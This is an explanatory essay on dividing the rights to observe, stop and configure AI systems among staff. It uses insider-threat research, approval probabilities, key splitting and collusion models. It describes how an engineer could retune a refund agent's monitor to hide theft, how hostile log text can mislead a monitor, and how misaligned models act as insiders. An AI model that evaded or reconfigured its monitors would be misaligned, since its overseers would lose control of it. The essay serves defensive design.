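# Separating the rights to observe, intervene in and configure AI systems

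## The rights to observe, to intervene and to configure

A company that builds or uses artificial intelligence has to decide which of its staff may observe what a system has done, intervene to stop it, and configure how it works. In a small team, one person often holds all three permissions. A larger company can divide them among different people so that no employee can do serious harm alone and cover it up, much as banks have different people sign payments and record them. But in an emergency, the person who sees the problem may then lack the permission to stop it.

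Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself through other software, to pay refunds. A second program, the monitor, reads the agent's activity and flags payments that look wrong. One engineer gives the agent its tasks, reads its logs, and can stop it. He can also edit the monitor when it raises too many false alarms. Each permission is reasonable, but together they allow him to steal money. He learns from the logs which payments the monitor has flagged before. He then sets the monitor to skip one account, tells the agent to pay a series of invented claims into it, stops the agent before the nightly run that compares refunds with returned goods, and restores the monitor's old settings. In the morning, his colleagues find a normal monitor, no alerts, and an agent that needed a restart. Without access to the monitor, he could still have stolen the money,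 but not without setting off alerts.

### What each right covers

An observation right is permission to read something about an AI system without changing it. An intervention right is permission to act on a running system by pausing, stopping or restarting it, blocking one of its users, or revoking its access. A configuration right is permission to change how the system behaves or how others watch it. Intervention and configuration can look similar. Cancelling an agent's password in the middle of a job is an intervention, while rewriting the list of who may hold such passwords is configuration because the change outlasts the job. Configuration also covers prompts, the texts that tell a model what to do, and the everyday tasks that staff give an agent.

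Observation rights are broadest inside a company that trains its own models. They cover the logs, customers' conversations, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Intervention means pausing a training run, withdrawing a model or cutting off a customer. Configuration covers training data, filters, prompts, the thresholds at which a monitor raises an alarm, and the access lists. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) add in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that employees, and the models they use internally, often have access to safety evaluations and security controls. Some staff work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters of the public product. Because these companies use their strongest models in-house for weeks or months before release, staff hold rights over systems that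 few outsiders have examined.

A firm that only deploys AI usually rents the model from a provider and never sees the weights. Its rights cover its own agents' logs, tools and spending limits, the customer data they touch, and the switch that stops them. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts, logging and some means to interrupt or halt an agent in its guidance. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. He also wants the controls on what a model can reach to sit outside the model. External controls matter particularly to a deploying firm because the provider's staff keep the right to configure the model itself, and the firm can divide only the rights it holds.

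### What each right endangers

Security engineers divide harm to information into three kinds. Confidentiality fails when the wrong person reads something, integrity when the wrong person changes it, and availability when the people who need it cannot use it. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder called the same three kinds of violation unauthorized release, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use, and described the last two as forms of sabotage. They wrote that the biggest complication is that the "intruder" may be an otherwise legitimate user.

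The first risk of observation is to confidentiality. Read access to model weights is dangerous to grant freely, because anyone who can read the file can copy it, and anyone with the copy can run the model. Delaney and colleagues point out that the developer has no control over a stolen copy, so the thieves can train away its safety measures. Logs are less sensitive, but they contain what customers typed, and a dishonest reader can learn from them what the monitor misses, as happened in the shop. Hiding the text of the conversations helps only partly because, as Saltzer and Schroeder noted, an intruder can infer some of the content from patterns of use alone.

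Configuration threatens integrity. Someone who raises a monitor's threshold can hide abuse without touching the agent. Someone who poisons training data can damage the next model as well as the present one, and Delaney and colleagues warn that such sabotage may compound over time and be hard to detect. Taking away a person's view of the data does not stop them from misusing this right, since the saboteur Saltzer and Schroeder describe does not need to see the information he changes. Configuration also affects the other two rights, because an edit to an access list can give its author a right to read or lock a colleague out.

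Intervention is the dangerous right for availability, although people in AI safety tend to think of it as purely protective. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, counts it as sabotage when an insider uses technical means to disrupt or stop normal operations. If an AI system sorts calls to an ambulance service, an employee with a grudge who is able to stop the system can do a good deal of harm in ten minutes. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, describe a real case from ordinary computing. Terry Childs, principal network engineer in San Francisco's telecommunications department, had legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network and denied the city administrative control over portions of it. The city thereby lost its own right to intervene in those portions and configure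 them. Restarting a system can also do damage if a colleague had stopped it for a good reason.

The three harms differ in how easily a company can recover from them. It can usually restart an agent that was wrongly stopped, and it can restore old settings if somebody notices that they changed, but it cannot take back a copy of the weights that has left its control.

### Older rules for dividing access

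Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles for protecting information long predate AI agents, but two of them apply directly to the shop. Least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main benefit is to limit the damage from an accident or an error. It also helps investigators, who have fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. But least privilege alone would not have stopped the engineer, because he had no more access than his job required. The fault was that the shop had defined his job to include reading logs, stopping the agent and quieting a noisy monitor.

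Their other principle, separation of privilege, is that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because different people, organisations or programs can keep the keys. Once the keys are held separately, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. They credited Roger Needham with making this observation in 1973. Their examples were the bank deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people both give the correct command.

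Twelve years later David Clark and David Wilson, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), turned from secrecy to the accountant's worry that somebody will falsify the books. In their model, users may handle important data only by running an approved program, which must take the data from one valid state to another. Clark and Wilson called this a well-formed transaction. The system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data, and every program logs enough for others to reconstruct what happened. The model divides rights at certification. The person who certifies that a program does what it should also decides who may use it, but may not run it.

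The scheme applies fairly easily to an AI system. An engineer would submit a new prompt to a release program instead of editing the agent's prompt file directly. The program would test the new prompt, log the old and new versions, and install the new one. A colleague would certify the release program but could not use it to install anything.

Such a rule can be static or dynamic. A static rule fixes roles in advance, for example by barring anyone in the group that instructs the agent from ever joining the group that edits the monitor. A dynamic rule depends on the case. For example, any of four engineers may approve a new prompt except the one who wrote it. Small teams seldom have enough people for static rules. Dynamic rules need more complex software, which must keep a reliable history of who did what to each item as well as a list of people and roles. The British security consultants Nash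 and Poland gave an example from commercial practice that the mechanisms of the US government's computer security criteria could not enforce by themselves, though it could be implemented efficiently. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions, which separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. Those rules are therefore better treated as one good design than as a test that every sound system must pass.

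All of these writers assume that more than one person is involved, but two different arrangements are easy to confuse. Separation of duties gives the steps of a task to different people, each of whom does their own step alone. Dual authorization, also known as the two-person rule, requires two people to approve a single step before it can happen. Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is closer to dual authorization, despite its name. In the shop, under separation of duties, the engineer would instruct the agent and a colleague would look after the monitor. Under dual authorization, the engineer could still edit the monitor, but no edit would take effect until a colleague agreed to it.

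Under separation of duties, an engineer can act at once within his own step, but he can't control the monitor that flags misuse of the agent. The money may be gone by the time it does. Dual authorization can prevent the misuse itself, but everyone, honest or not, must wait for each approval, and the wait is useless if the second person approves without reading. How much a second approver lowers the odds of abuse can partly be calculated. Neither arrangement works if the two people collude.

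The second reviewer also has to be a human, or at least something that fails differently from the first. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that one AI agent reviewing another gives weaker assurance than two humans would, because agents with similar training data are likely to share blind spots and may fall for the same hostile input. A human could approve each action the agents propose, but people who spend their days authorising actions they did not start grow tired and approve them without proper scrutiny.

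### People and programs as insiders

CISA defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. This includes current and former employees, contractors, vendors and repair workers with a badge, and it does not imply guilt. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The wide sense is more useful for granting permissions, since nobody knows at that moment who will later betray trust. Careful hiring is not enough, because Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders, in their narrow sense, became active only after they had joined. A rogue insider is an insider in the wide sense who deliberately abuses their access.

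Most insiders who cause harm may not be malicious. CISA distinguishes negligent insiders, who know the rules but ignore them, from those who cause harm by accident, such as by mistyping an address and sending a confidential document to a competitor. Malicious insiders act for gain or out of a grievance, and some collude with outside criminals. Martin and Mercer add a scale of outside influence, from people who act on their own to people whom someone else manipulates, directs or coerces. They rate insiders recruited by a hostile state, or by a similarly capable outside power, as potentially the most harmful.

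How much dividing rights helps depends on the kind of insider. A second approver may well catch a careless mistake. Dividing rights also helps a coerced employee, who can truthfully tell a blackmailer that he is unable to act alone. It does little against two colleagues who collude. Delaney and colleagues analyse the danger from insiders in terms of means, motive and opportunity, and a company that redraws its access lists changes only the opportunity.

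Security writers now use the word "insider" for AI agents as well as for people. Martin and Mercer did so in 2025, noting that their definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the evaluation group Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, argue that AI models qualify on two grounds. Models have authorised access, since government agencies now let them into classified networks and sensitive data. They can also do harm with that access, and the usual American definitions cover harm done "wittingly or unwittingly", so the argument does not depend on whether a model can intend anything. Nadella does not think models are malicious, but he would also treat them as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be taken over by an attacker. By October 2026 his company, Microsoft, was selling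 the idea under its own term, "agentic insider" (Riley 2026, *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents*).

Official guidance has moved more slowly. CISA revised its insider guide on September 9, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), several security executives called this a gap. Some of them sell software for managing the accounts of people and programs, so they have an interest in a wider definition of insider threats. But they are right about the access, because an agent with a standing password to the payments system can empty an account whether or not the guide classes it as an insider.

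Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose. That seems too strong, because a person, unlike a model, can fear dismissal or prison, and a model's carelessness can be repeated across a thousand copies. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving models and human insiders as separate sources of danger, while noting that both can lead to sabotage, catastrophic misuse or the theft of weights. It is clearer to follow them in using "insider" only for people and to call AI agents "AI agents".

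Saltzer and Schroeder defined a "principal" as the entity to which a system grants permissions, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If an agent runs under an engineer's account, the two are a single principal. Nobody can then tell from the log which of them took an action, and a rogue insider can blame the agent. That alone is enough reason to give the agent its own account.

### An access table

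The table below is a first draft that the shop might write once it has grown and runs a model on its own servers. The duty officer is the person on call at night. The letters mark the two combinations of rights that let one person both act and conceal the action.

| Role | Read logs (observe) | Read weights (observe) | Stop or restart agent (intervene) | Instruct agent (configure) | Edit monitor (configure) | Edit access lists (configure) |
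|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent engineer | yes | no | yes | **yes (A)** | **yes (A)** | no |
| Monitor maintainer | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Security analyst | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Duty officer | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Systems administrator | no | **yes (B)** | no | no | no | **yes (B)** |

Combination A allows the refund theft, because the engineer can use one right to direct the agent and the other to stop the monitor from detecting the theft. Removing the engineer's access to the monitor fixes this, and the monitor already has a maintainer. The shop would have to put up with false alarms while the maintainer is away, but the engineer and the duty officer could both still stop the agent in an emergency. The maintainer could still stop the monitor from detecting a theft, but he would need an accomplice to instruct the agent.

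The analyst's row looks restrictive. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) advises against letting the person who reads the alerts also tune the monitor, which some firms would allow, because whoever observes actions should not rewrite the expectations by which they judge them. The paper also recommends that the agent have no power over the monitor's settings, passwords or stored evidence, and that information flow only from the agent to the monitor. Even then, hostile text in the agent's logs can mislead the monitor that reads it.

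Combination B is harder to repair. The administrator can add a former contractor's account to the list for the weights, copy the file under that name and then remove the account, leaving a log that attributes the copy to the contractor. Removing the administrator's own right to read the weights changes little, because he can restore it. Saltzer and Schroeder were considering this problem when they asked whether there was any way that O'Hara could access file X. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the list for the file, then whether he may change the list, then whether he may change who may change the list, and so on. A table of permissions cannot end that regress by itself. The shop can end it by requiring a second person to approve any change to the list for the weights, or at least by sending a record of every change to a place where the administrator has no rights.

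## How a second approver changes the odds of abuse and of delay

If a change to the access list for the weights needs a second person's approval, a rogue administrator has to find an accomplice, deceive a colleague or hope that the colleague isn't paying attention. How much safer the weights become depends on a few probabilities. The ones used here are round numbers chosen to illustrate the calculation, not estimates of how many people at AI companies are dishonest.

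### Counting rogue insiders

Suppose n people hold a right and each is rogue with probability p, independently of the others. Under k-of-n approval, an action goes ahead when any k of the holders approve it, so rogue holders can act without anyone else's help only if there are at least k of them.

Take one particular group of j people. The chance that all of them are rogue and everybody else is honest is pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ. The number of different groups of that size is C(n, j) = n!/(j!(n − j)!). Multiplying the two gives the chance of exactly j rogue insiders, and adding up the results for every j from k to n gives the binomial formula:

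P(at least k rogue) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j = k, k + 1, …, n

If each of 20 people independently has a 1% chance of being rogue, the chance that none is rogue is 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, which leaves an 18.2% chance of at least one. The chance of exactly one is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5%, which leaves 1.7% for two or more. On these assumptions, requiring a second approval makes the group about eleven times less likely to contain enough rogue insiders to act.

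Cutting the company's list from 20 people to 5 also lowers the chance of at least one rogue insider, from 18.2% to 4.9%, without making anyone wait for an approval. If two of the five must approve, abuse takes two rogue insiders, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. But a list can become too short. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) notes that each extra guard at a nuclear site raises the chance that one of them is working with the attackers, but a very small force may not have enough people to keep two present at each critical task.

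### Accomplices and inattentive approvers

The 1.7% figure assumes that insiders go rogue independently and that any two rogues would find each other. The second assumption makes the rule look weaker than it is. It is worth having software pick the approver at random, because a rogue insider then has a 1% chance of getting another rogue. If the insider can choose an approver from the other 19 people, the chance that at least one of them is rogue is 17.4%, though the insider still has to work out which one.

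Independence is the more dangerous assumption. An intelligence service that has recruited one engineer may also recruit a colleague, and an honest colleague may be deceived. Let c be the probability that a lone rogue insider can recruit or deceive the second approver. Requiring the second approval reduces his chance of success from 100% only to c, however rare rogue insiders are in general. For the group of 20, the chance of abuse is then roughly 1.7% plus c times 16.5%. If c is 30%, the total is 6.6%, about a third of the risk with no second approver but four times the binomial formula's result.

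Some fraudsters work with partners. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of fraud by people against their own employers. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more acted together. This doesn't prove that collusion makes a fraud bigger, since the largest sums may be the ones that nobody can reach alone. Either way, a company that protects its most valuable assets with several approvers should expect the people who get past them to be working together.

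An honest approver can also miss a bad request by not checking it carefully. If he catches a fraction d of the bad requests that reach him, 1 − d of the risk remains. With both weaknesses, the rogue insider succeeds if he wins the approver over (probability c), or if he doesn't and the approver misses the request (probability (1 − c)(1 − d)). These add up to 1 − d(1 − c), so the second approver prevents a share d(1 − c) of the abuse. If c is 10% and d is 80%, that share is 72%.

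That calculation covers a single attempt. If the approver only declines a suspicious request, the insider can reword it and send it again. An honest approver who misses one bad request in five has a 49% chance of letting through at least one of three. A refusal therefore needs to alert someone else.

Adding a third person to make up for an inattentive second can let more abuse through, because people may relax when they know that somebody else will check. Two honest approvers who each catch 80% of abusive requests would together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, a condition that two AI reviewers with similar training may not meet. If each approver relies on the other and their catch rates fall to 50%, the pair misses 25%, compared with 20% for one approver who feels responsible. The pair does better than that single approver only if each catches more than about 55%.

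The political scientist Scott Sagan had raised the same worry about nuclear guards, which he called "social shirking". In one of his models, each guard is 75% effective alone and loses 15 percentage points for every guard added, so a force of six has no effectiveness at all. Bunn replied that no public data supported the 15% figure. He showed that if each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, it no longer falls to zero. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation can't supply the missing data. Whether a third approver is worth having depends on d, which a company can measure by sending its approvers fake bad requests.

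### The same sum for emergencies

A second approver makes abuse less likely but delay more likely, because in an emergency the company needs two honest people to respond instead of one. Suppose four people are on call and each has a 90% chance of being reachable in time. If one approval is enough, the response fails only when all four are unreachable, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If two are required, the response also fails when exactly one person is reachable. That adds 4 × 0.9 × 0.1³, or 36 in 10,000, for a total of 37 in 10,000.

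| Approvals needed | Enough rogue insiders among 20 people | Too few reachable among 4 on call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.37% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.2% |

The first column measures a standing danger and the second a failure rate per emergency, so one can't be meaningfully subtracted from the other. A second approval removes most of the standing danger and adds few failed responses, while a third removes little more of the danger and makes failed responses fourteen times as common.

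Requiring a second approver causes many more failures at a small company. With two people on call, needing one fails in 1% of emergencies and needing both fails in 19%. The requirement therefore adds 1,800 failures per 10,000 emergencies, compared with 36 at a large company. The approvers' availability is also hardly independent. The outage that causes the emergency may also take down the chat system they would use to respond, and at four in the morning they are all asleep.

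### Honest people who judge badly

So far every request has been plainly good or bad, and the approvers have differed only in honesty and attention. In ordinary work the harder problem is that honest people disagree about whether a new prompt or a lower alarm threshold is a good idea. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) analyses how an organisation's structure turns its members' errors into errors of the whole. Each member approves a proposal with probability p, which is p₁ for a good proposal and a lower p₂ for a bad one. In a hierarchy, a proposal moves up a chain and all n members must approve it, so it passes with probability pⁿ. In a polyarchy, any one member can approve it, so the probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a committee, the members consider the proposal at the same time and k of the n must vote for it, so the binomial formula applies again.

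Suppose that each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Hierarchy of three | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Committee, two of three | 97.2% | 10.4% |
| Polyarchy of three | 99.9% | 48.8% |

The hierarchy stops almost every bad proposal but also more than a quarter of the good ones. The polyarchy does the reverse. Requiring approval from two of three reviewers produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single reviewer does, but it takes three people's time. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on the same models, found that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually not the best structures. A company also can't eliminate error by enlarging the committee. According to a theorem from engineering, a perfectly reliable system can be built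 from unreliable parts, but Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, pointed out that this requires an infinite number of parts, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

Sah and Stiglitz summarise an organisation's proposals with a ratio, β, which is the expected loss from bad proposals divided by the expected gain from good ones if the organisation approved everything. The higher β is, the more votes the organisation should require. For the three reviewers in the table, requiring one approval is best when β is below about 0.07, two when it is between 0.07 and 2.5, and all three when it is above 2.5.

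This is a reason to treat rights differently even if every employee is honest. Perhaps only one request in a thousand to copy the weights is a mistake, but if that mistake does ten thousand times as much harm as a normal copy does good, β is about 10 and all three should have to agree. If one emergency stop in fifty is a mistake, and a mistaken stop does as much harm as a justified one prevents, β is 0.02 and anybody should be able to press the button.

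Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. A rogue reviewer approves his own bad proposal every time, so the hierarchy's 0.8% doesn't measure how well it prevents abuse.

They also discuss delay briefly. If the loss from waiting grows with the length of the chain, the hierarchy is the slowest of the three structures and the committee the fastest, because its members all look at the proposal at once. Emergency approval systems should therefore page everyone together and act as soon as k of them approve. Suppose each person takes ten minutes on average to answer and is equally likely to do so in any given minute. The first of four answers arrives after 2.5 minutes on average and the second after 5.8, while two named managers who have to sign one after the other take an average of 20 minutes.

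### Splitting a key

A company can have ordinary software count the approvals, but whoever administers that software may be able to edit the count. Cryptographers have a way to make the approvals themselves necessary to carry out the action. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, every group of five needs a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are C(11, 5) = 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

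Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. The person splitting a secret number chooses a random polynomial of that degree whose value at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each participant a different point on the curve, excluding the one at x = 0. Any k participants can combine their points to reconstruct the polynomial and find the secret.

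For example, let the secret be 7 and let any two of four people be able to recover it. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With the prime 17 and the line y = 7 + 3x, the four people receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 13, 16 and 2. The first and fourth together can work out that the slope is 3 and the secret is 7. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. Exactly one such line exists for each of the 17 possible secrets, so she has learned nothing about the secret. Real keys use the same method with far larger primes.

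In the shop, the secret would be the key that decrypts the stored weights. An administrator could not then grant himself access by editing a list, because the list does not contain the missing pieces of the key.

Shamir noted that giving every executive a copy of the key that signs a company's cheques is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring every executive to take part is safe but inconvenient. He suggested requiring three signatures. He also warned that giving each member a veto can paralyse a group. If k of n approvers must agree, n − k + 1 of them can block an action by refusing. With two approvers who must both agree, a single rogue insider can therefore block a necessary step without doing anything that looks like an attack. If any two of four can approve, three would have to refuse. Executives can also hold different numbers of pieces of the key. In Shamir's example, where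 three pieces are needed to sign, the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs only one colleague.

In the 2025 election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional society of cryptographers, three trustees each held part of the key to the votes, and all three parts were needed for the count. *When your security is too secure*, which reproduces the association's announcement, says this was meant to prevent two trustees from colluding to learn individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee irretrievably lost his key. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that the association had to void the election and moved to requiring only two of the three trustees. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a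 key, the count fails 14% of the time when all three are required and 0.7% of the time when two are enough. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

Shamir's scheme is vulnerable when the pieces of the key are combined. In his cheque example, the signing device briefly rebuilds the key and then destroys it, so anyone who has tampered with the device can keep a copy. Newer threshold schemes avoid this by letting the holders sign or decrypt jointly while the key stays in pieces. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers to submit such schemes (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). In September and October, NIST hosted 24 talks previewing submissions, so public reference designs are still some way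 off.

No scheme of this kind can distinguish an honest approval from a corrupt one. In Shamir's version, k conspiring holders can even combine their pieces on a private laptop, where no system would log it.

### What makes approvers collude

Economists have studied collusion mainly in firms and in regulation, where a supervisor reports on somebody to a superior who can't observe that person directly. In the simplest case in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985), a worker makes parts, an engineer samples them for faults, and the firm observes only that the parts have arrived. If the firm can see every payment between the two, it can easily get honest reports by paying the engineer a fixed salary, because he then has nothing to gain by lying. But if the firm punishes reported faults and the two can trade favours in secret, they do better by reporting few faults and sharing the gain.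 In this extreme case, the engineer's reports become worthless and the firm would do better not to hire him.

The favours need not be bribes. Tirole's examples include foremen who cover for their workers in return for a quiet workshop and defence contractors who hire the officials they have dealt with. Such favours are hard to prove, since the contractor can always say it hired the official for his talent. Two engineers who approve each other's changes every day are in a similar position. Each has a reason to approve quickly and ask few questions, because the next request will be his own. This can raise c even if neither engineer proposes a conspiracy.

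*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added a second form of collusion, in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop looking. This form is harder for a company to investigate after an abuse, because an approver who agreed not to look leaves the same log entry as one who was too tired to check carefully.

Tirole argues that long relationships make these bargains easier to keep, which he sees as a reason for organisations to rotate staff, bring in outside auditors and follow fixed rules that leave the supervisor little discretion. He also notes that outsiders such as consultants are expensive and often have less access to information. The lack of information matters at an AI company, where a stranger to the project may be unable to tell a harmless change to a monitor from a harmful one. Rotation therefore helps only if the new approver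 can understand what he is approving. For example, a close colleague who catches 90% of bad requests but whom an insider can win over 30% of the time prevents 63% of abuse, while a stranger who catches 60% and can be won over 5% of the time prevents 57%.

Another remedy is to give each supervisor only part of the information. *Separation of Regulators against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) models a firm overseen by several self-interested regulators. Splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among them can limit each regulator's freedom to strike a private deal with the firm. But *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) finds, in a related model, that two regulators allocate resources less efficiently than one. These are models of regulation and shouldn't be used to estimate figures for an AI company, but the idea carries over fairly well. If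 one approver reads the proposed change to the prompt and another sees only how the agent behaves under it in a test, neither can promise a rogue engineer that the change will pass.

Tirole's extreme result also depends on the firm seeing only the delivery. If the firm can observe some outcome that reflects the true quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that outcome to give him a reason to be strict. In the shop, the nightly comparison of refunds with returned goods is such an outcome, and it checks both the approver and the engineer as long as neither can switch it off.

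### When to add an approver

A company should add an approver when the abuse it can expect to prevent is worth more than the number of emergencies times the cost of the added delay in each. For one right over one year, the condition is:

a × L × d(1 − c) > E × D

Here a is the expected number of attempts at abuse, L is the loss if one succeeds, and d(1 − c) is the share of attempts that the approver prevents. E is the number of emergencies in which somebody needs to use the right, and D is the expected loss per emergency from waiting for the extra approval or failing to get it. If the approval also slows everyday work, the loss from that belongs on the right-hand side too.

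Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone tries to abuse the right to copy the weights, a stolen copy would cost the company $50 million, and a second approver prevents 72% of abuse. The approver then saves an expected $360,000 a year. If the company urgently needs to copy the weights twice a year, perhaps to move them out of a failing data centre, and waiting for approval costs $5,000 each time, the delays cost $10,000 a year.

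If the right to stop the refund agent carries the same 1% chance of abuse, and a malicious stop costs $20,000 ($100 a minute until a colleague restarts the agent), a second approver saves $144 a year. But the second approval also makes it slower and less certain that someone will stop the agent in each of the year's twelve emergencies. With four people on call, it adds 36 failures per 10,000 attempts. If a runaway agent that nobody stops costs $200,000, those failures add an average of $720 per emergency. Three minutes of extra waiting add another $300, for a total of about $12,000 a year. With two people on call, the extra failures alone would cost $432,000 a year.

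The inputs are invented, but the answers don't depend on getting them exactly right. The chance of abuse would have to be 36 times lower before the second approver for copying did more harm than good, and some 85 times higher before one for stopping the agent did more good than harm. When the expected harm and benefit are close for a right, the company can't tell from these estimates whether a second approver would help.

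The two cases differ mostly in whether the action can be undone. L is small for a stop because a restart undoes it, but large for a copy of the weights because the copying can't be reversed. A colleague can therefore review a stop an hour later, which limits the damage without delaying anyone, but has to check a request to copy the weights before the copying happens.

Changes to settings lie in between, since the harm they do depends on how soon somebody notices them. ACFE found that a typical fraud ran for twelve months before anyone detected it. A bad change that stays hidden that long may do a year's damage, which is a reason to require advance approval unless the company can reasonably expect to notice within hours.

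Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a thief is copying the weights, cutting the connection causes some downtime, but hesitating may let the thief finish, so one person should be able to cut it. The ambulance service is a harder case because a wrongful stop and a delayed one could both lead to deaths, and applying the rule then means comparing two very large numbers that nobody knows. The service would do better to make the stop button hand calls to human dispatchers instead of leaving them unanswered. A wrongful stop would then do far less harm, and the service could let one person press the button.

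## What insider cases and experiments on double checks show

AI companies don't publish how often insiders misuse their access or collude with colleagues, or how many bad requests an approver catches, so the evidence has to come from court cases, nuclear sites, laboratory games and hospital wards. Some of it suggests that a routine double check catches far fewer than 80% of mistakes.

### Cases that reached a court

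CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has collected insider cases since 2001, starting with a study sponsored by the US Secret Service. The institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* traces the collection to 150 cases from American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. The collection had grown to more than 700 cases by the time of CERT's *Appendix D. Insider Threat Database Structure*, and to over 3,000 by the seventh edition of the guide (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021).

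In the guide's tally of the most common methods, saboteurs changed critical data in 135 incidents, deleted it in 91 and denied service to others in 79, so the power to change things led to more of these cases than the power to stop them. Thieves emailed information out in 141 incidents and used removable drives in 90, but they used paper in 80 and passed it on by word of mouth in 42. Dividing rights can't prevent word of mouth, because anyone entitled to read a document can repeat what it contains.

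Gardner and colleagues recommend separating duties in every business process, and two of their cases show where this would and wouldn't help. In one, an executive director had access to his organisation's bank accounts and its accounting system. He wrote cheques to himself, entered the names of regular suppliers as the payees, and altered the bank statements to match invoices he had invented. A court ordered him to repay $400,000. Like the engineer in the online shop, he could both take the money and edit the record of it. A colleague who received the statements directly from the bank would probably have noticed the theft.

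In the other case, a clerk at a department of motor vehicles and three accomplices sold more than 1,000 fraudulent driving licences over five years, at $800 to $1,600 each. One insider took the payment in the car park and another processed the applicant indoors. The conspirators already shared the work, so splitting the job between two of them would not have stopped them. Investigators caught them by keeping the office under surveillance.

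Gardner and colleagues warn that employees can easily get around a separation of duties that exists only as a policy. If engineers' accounts let them edit the monitor, they can do so even when a handbook forbids it. People also accumulate rights as they change jobs, because employers grant the access that the new job needs and forget to withdraw the old. If the shop's agent engineer moved to the team that maintains the monitor, he could end up with the same combination of rights that allowed the refund theft, even though nobody had decided to give it to him.

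CERT's collection is much better evidence about methods than about rates. It contains only publicly disclosed cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable, so the facts are dependable. But it leaves out insiders who were never caught, those whose employers dismissed them quietly, and abuses that separation of duties prevented. One also can't estimate from the 3,000 cases how likely any given employee is to be rogue without knowing how many employees had similar access and never abused it.

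### Insiders who work together

The same problem affects estimates of collusion. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) gathers failures from intelligence agencies, armies, banks, casinos and other organisations as lessons for nuclear sites. In one database it cites, about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies of several insiders.

The true share of conspiracies could be higher or lower, depending on who gets caught. Suppose the police catch half of the insiders who act alone but only a quarter of the conspiracies, perhaps because conspirators cover for each other. For every 100 known crimes, there would be 220 in total, 180 by lone insiders and 40 by conspirators, so the true share would be 18%. If conspiracies were instead twice as likely as lone crimes to be discovered, because more people can talk, the share would be about 5%.

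Neither figure measures the chance that a rogue insider who needs an accomplice can find one. Many of the criminals in the database presumably never looked for a partner because they didn't need one. Once a company requires two approvals, insiders who would have acted alone either give up or look for a partner, and nobody knows how many would do each.

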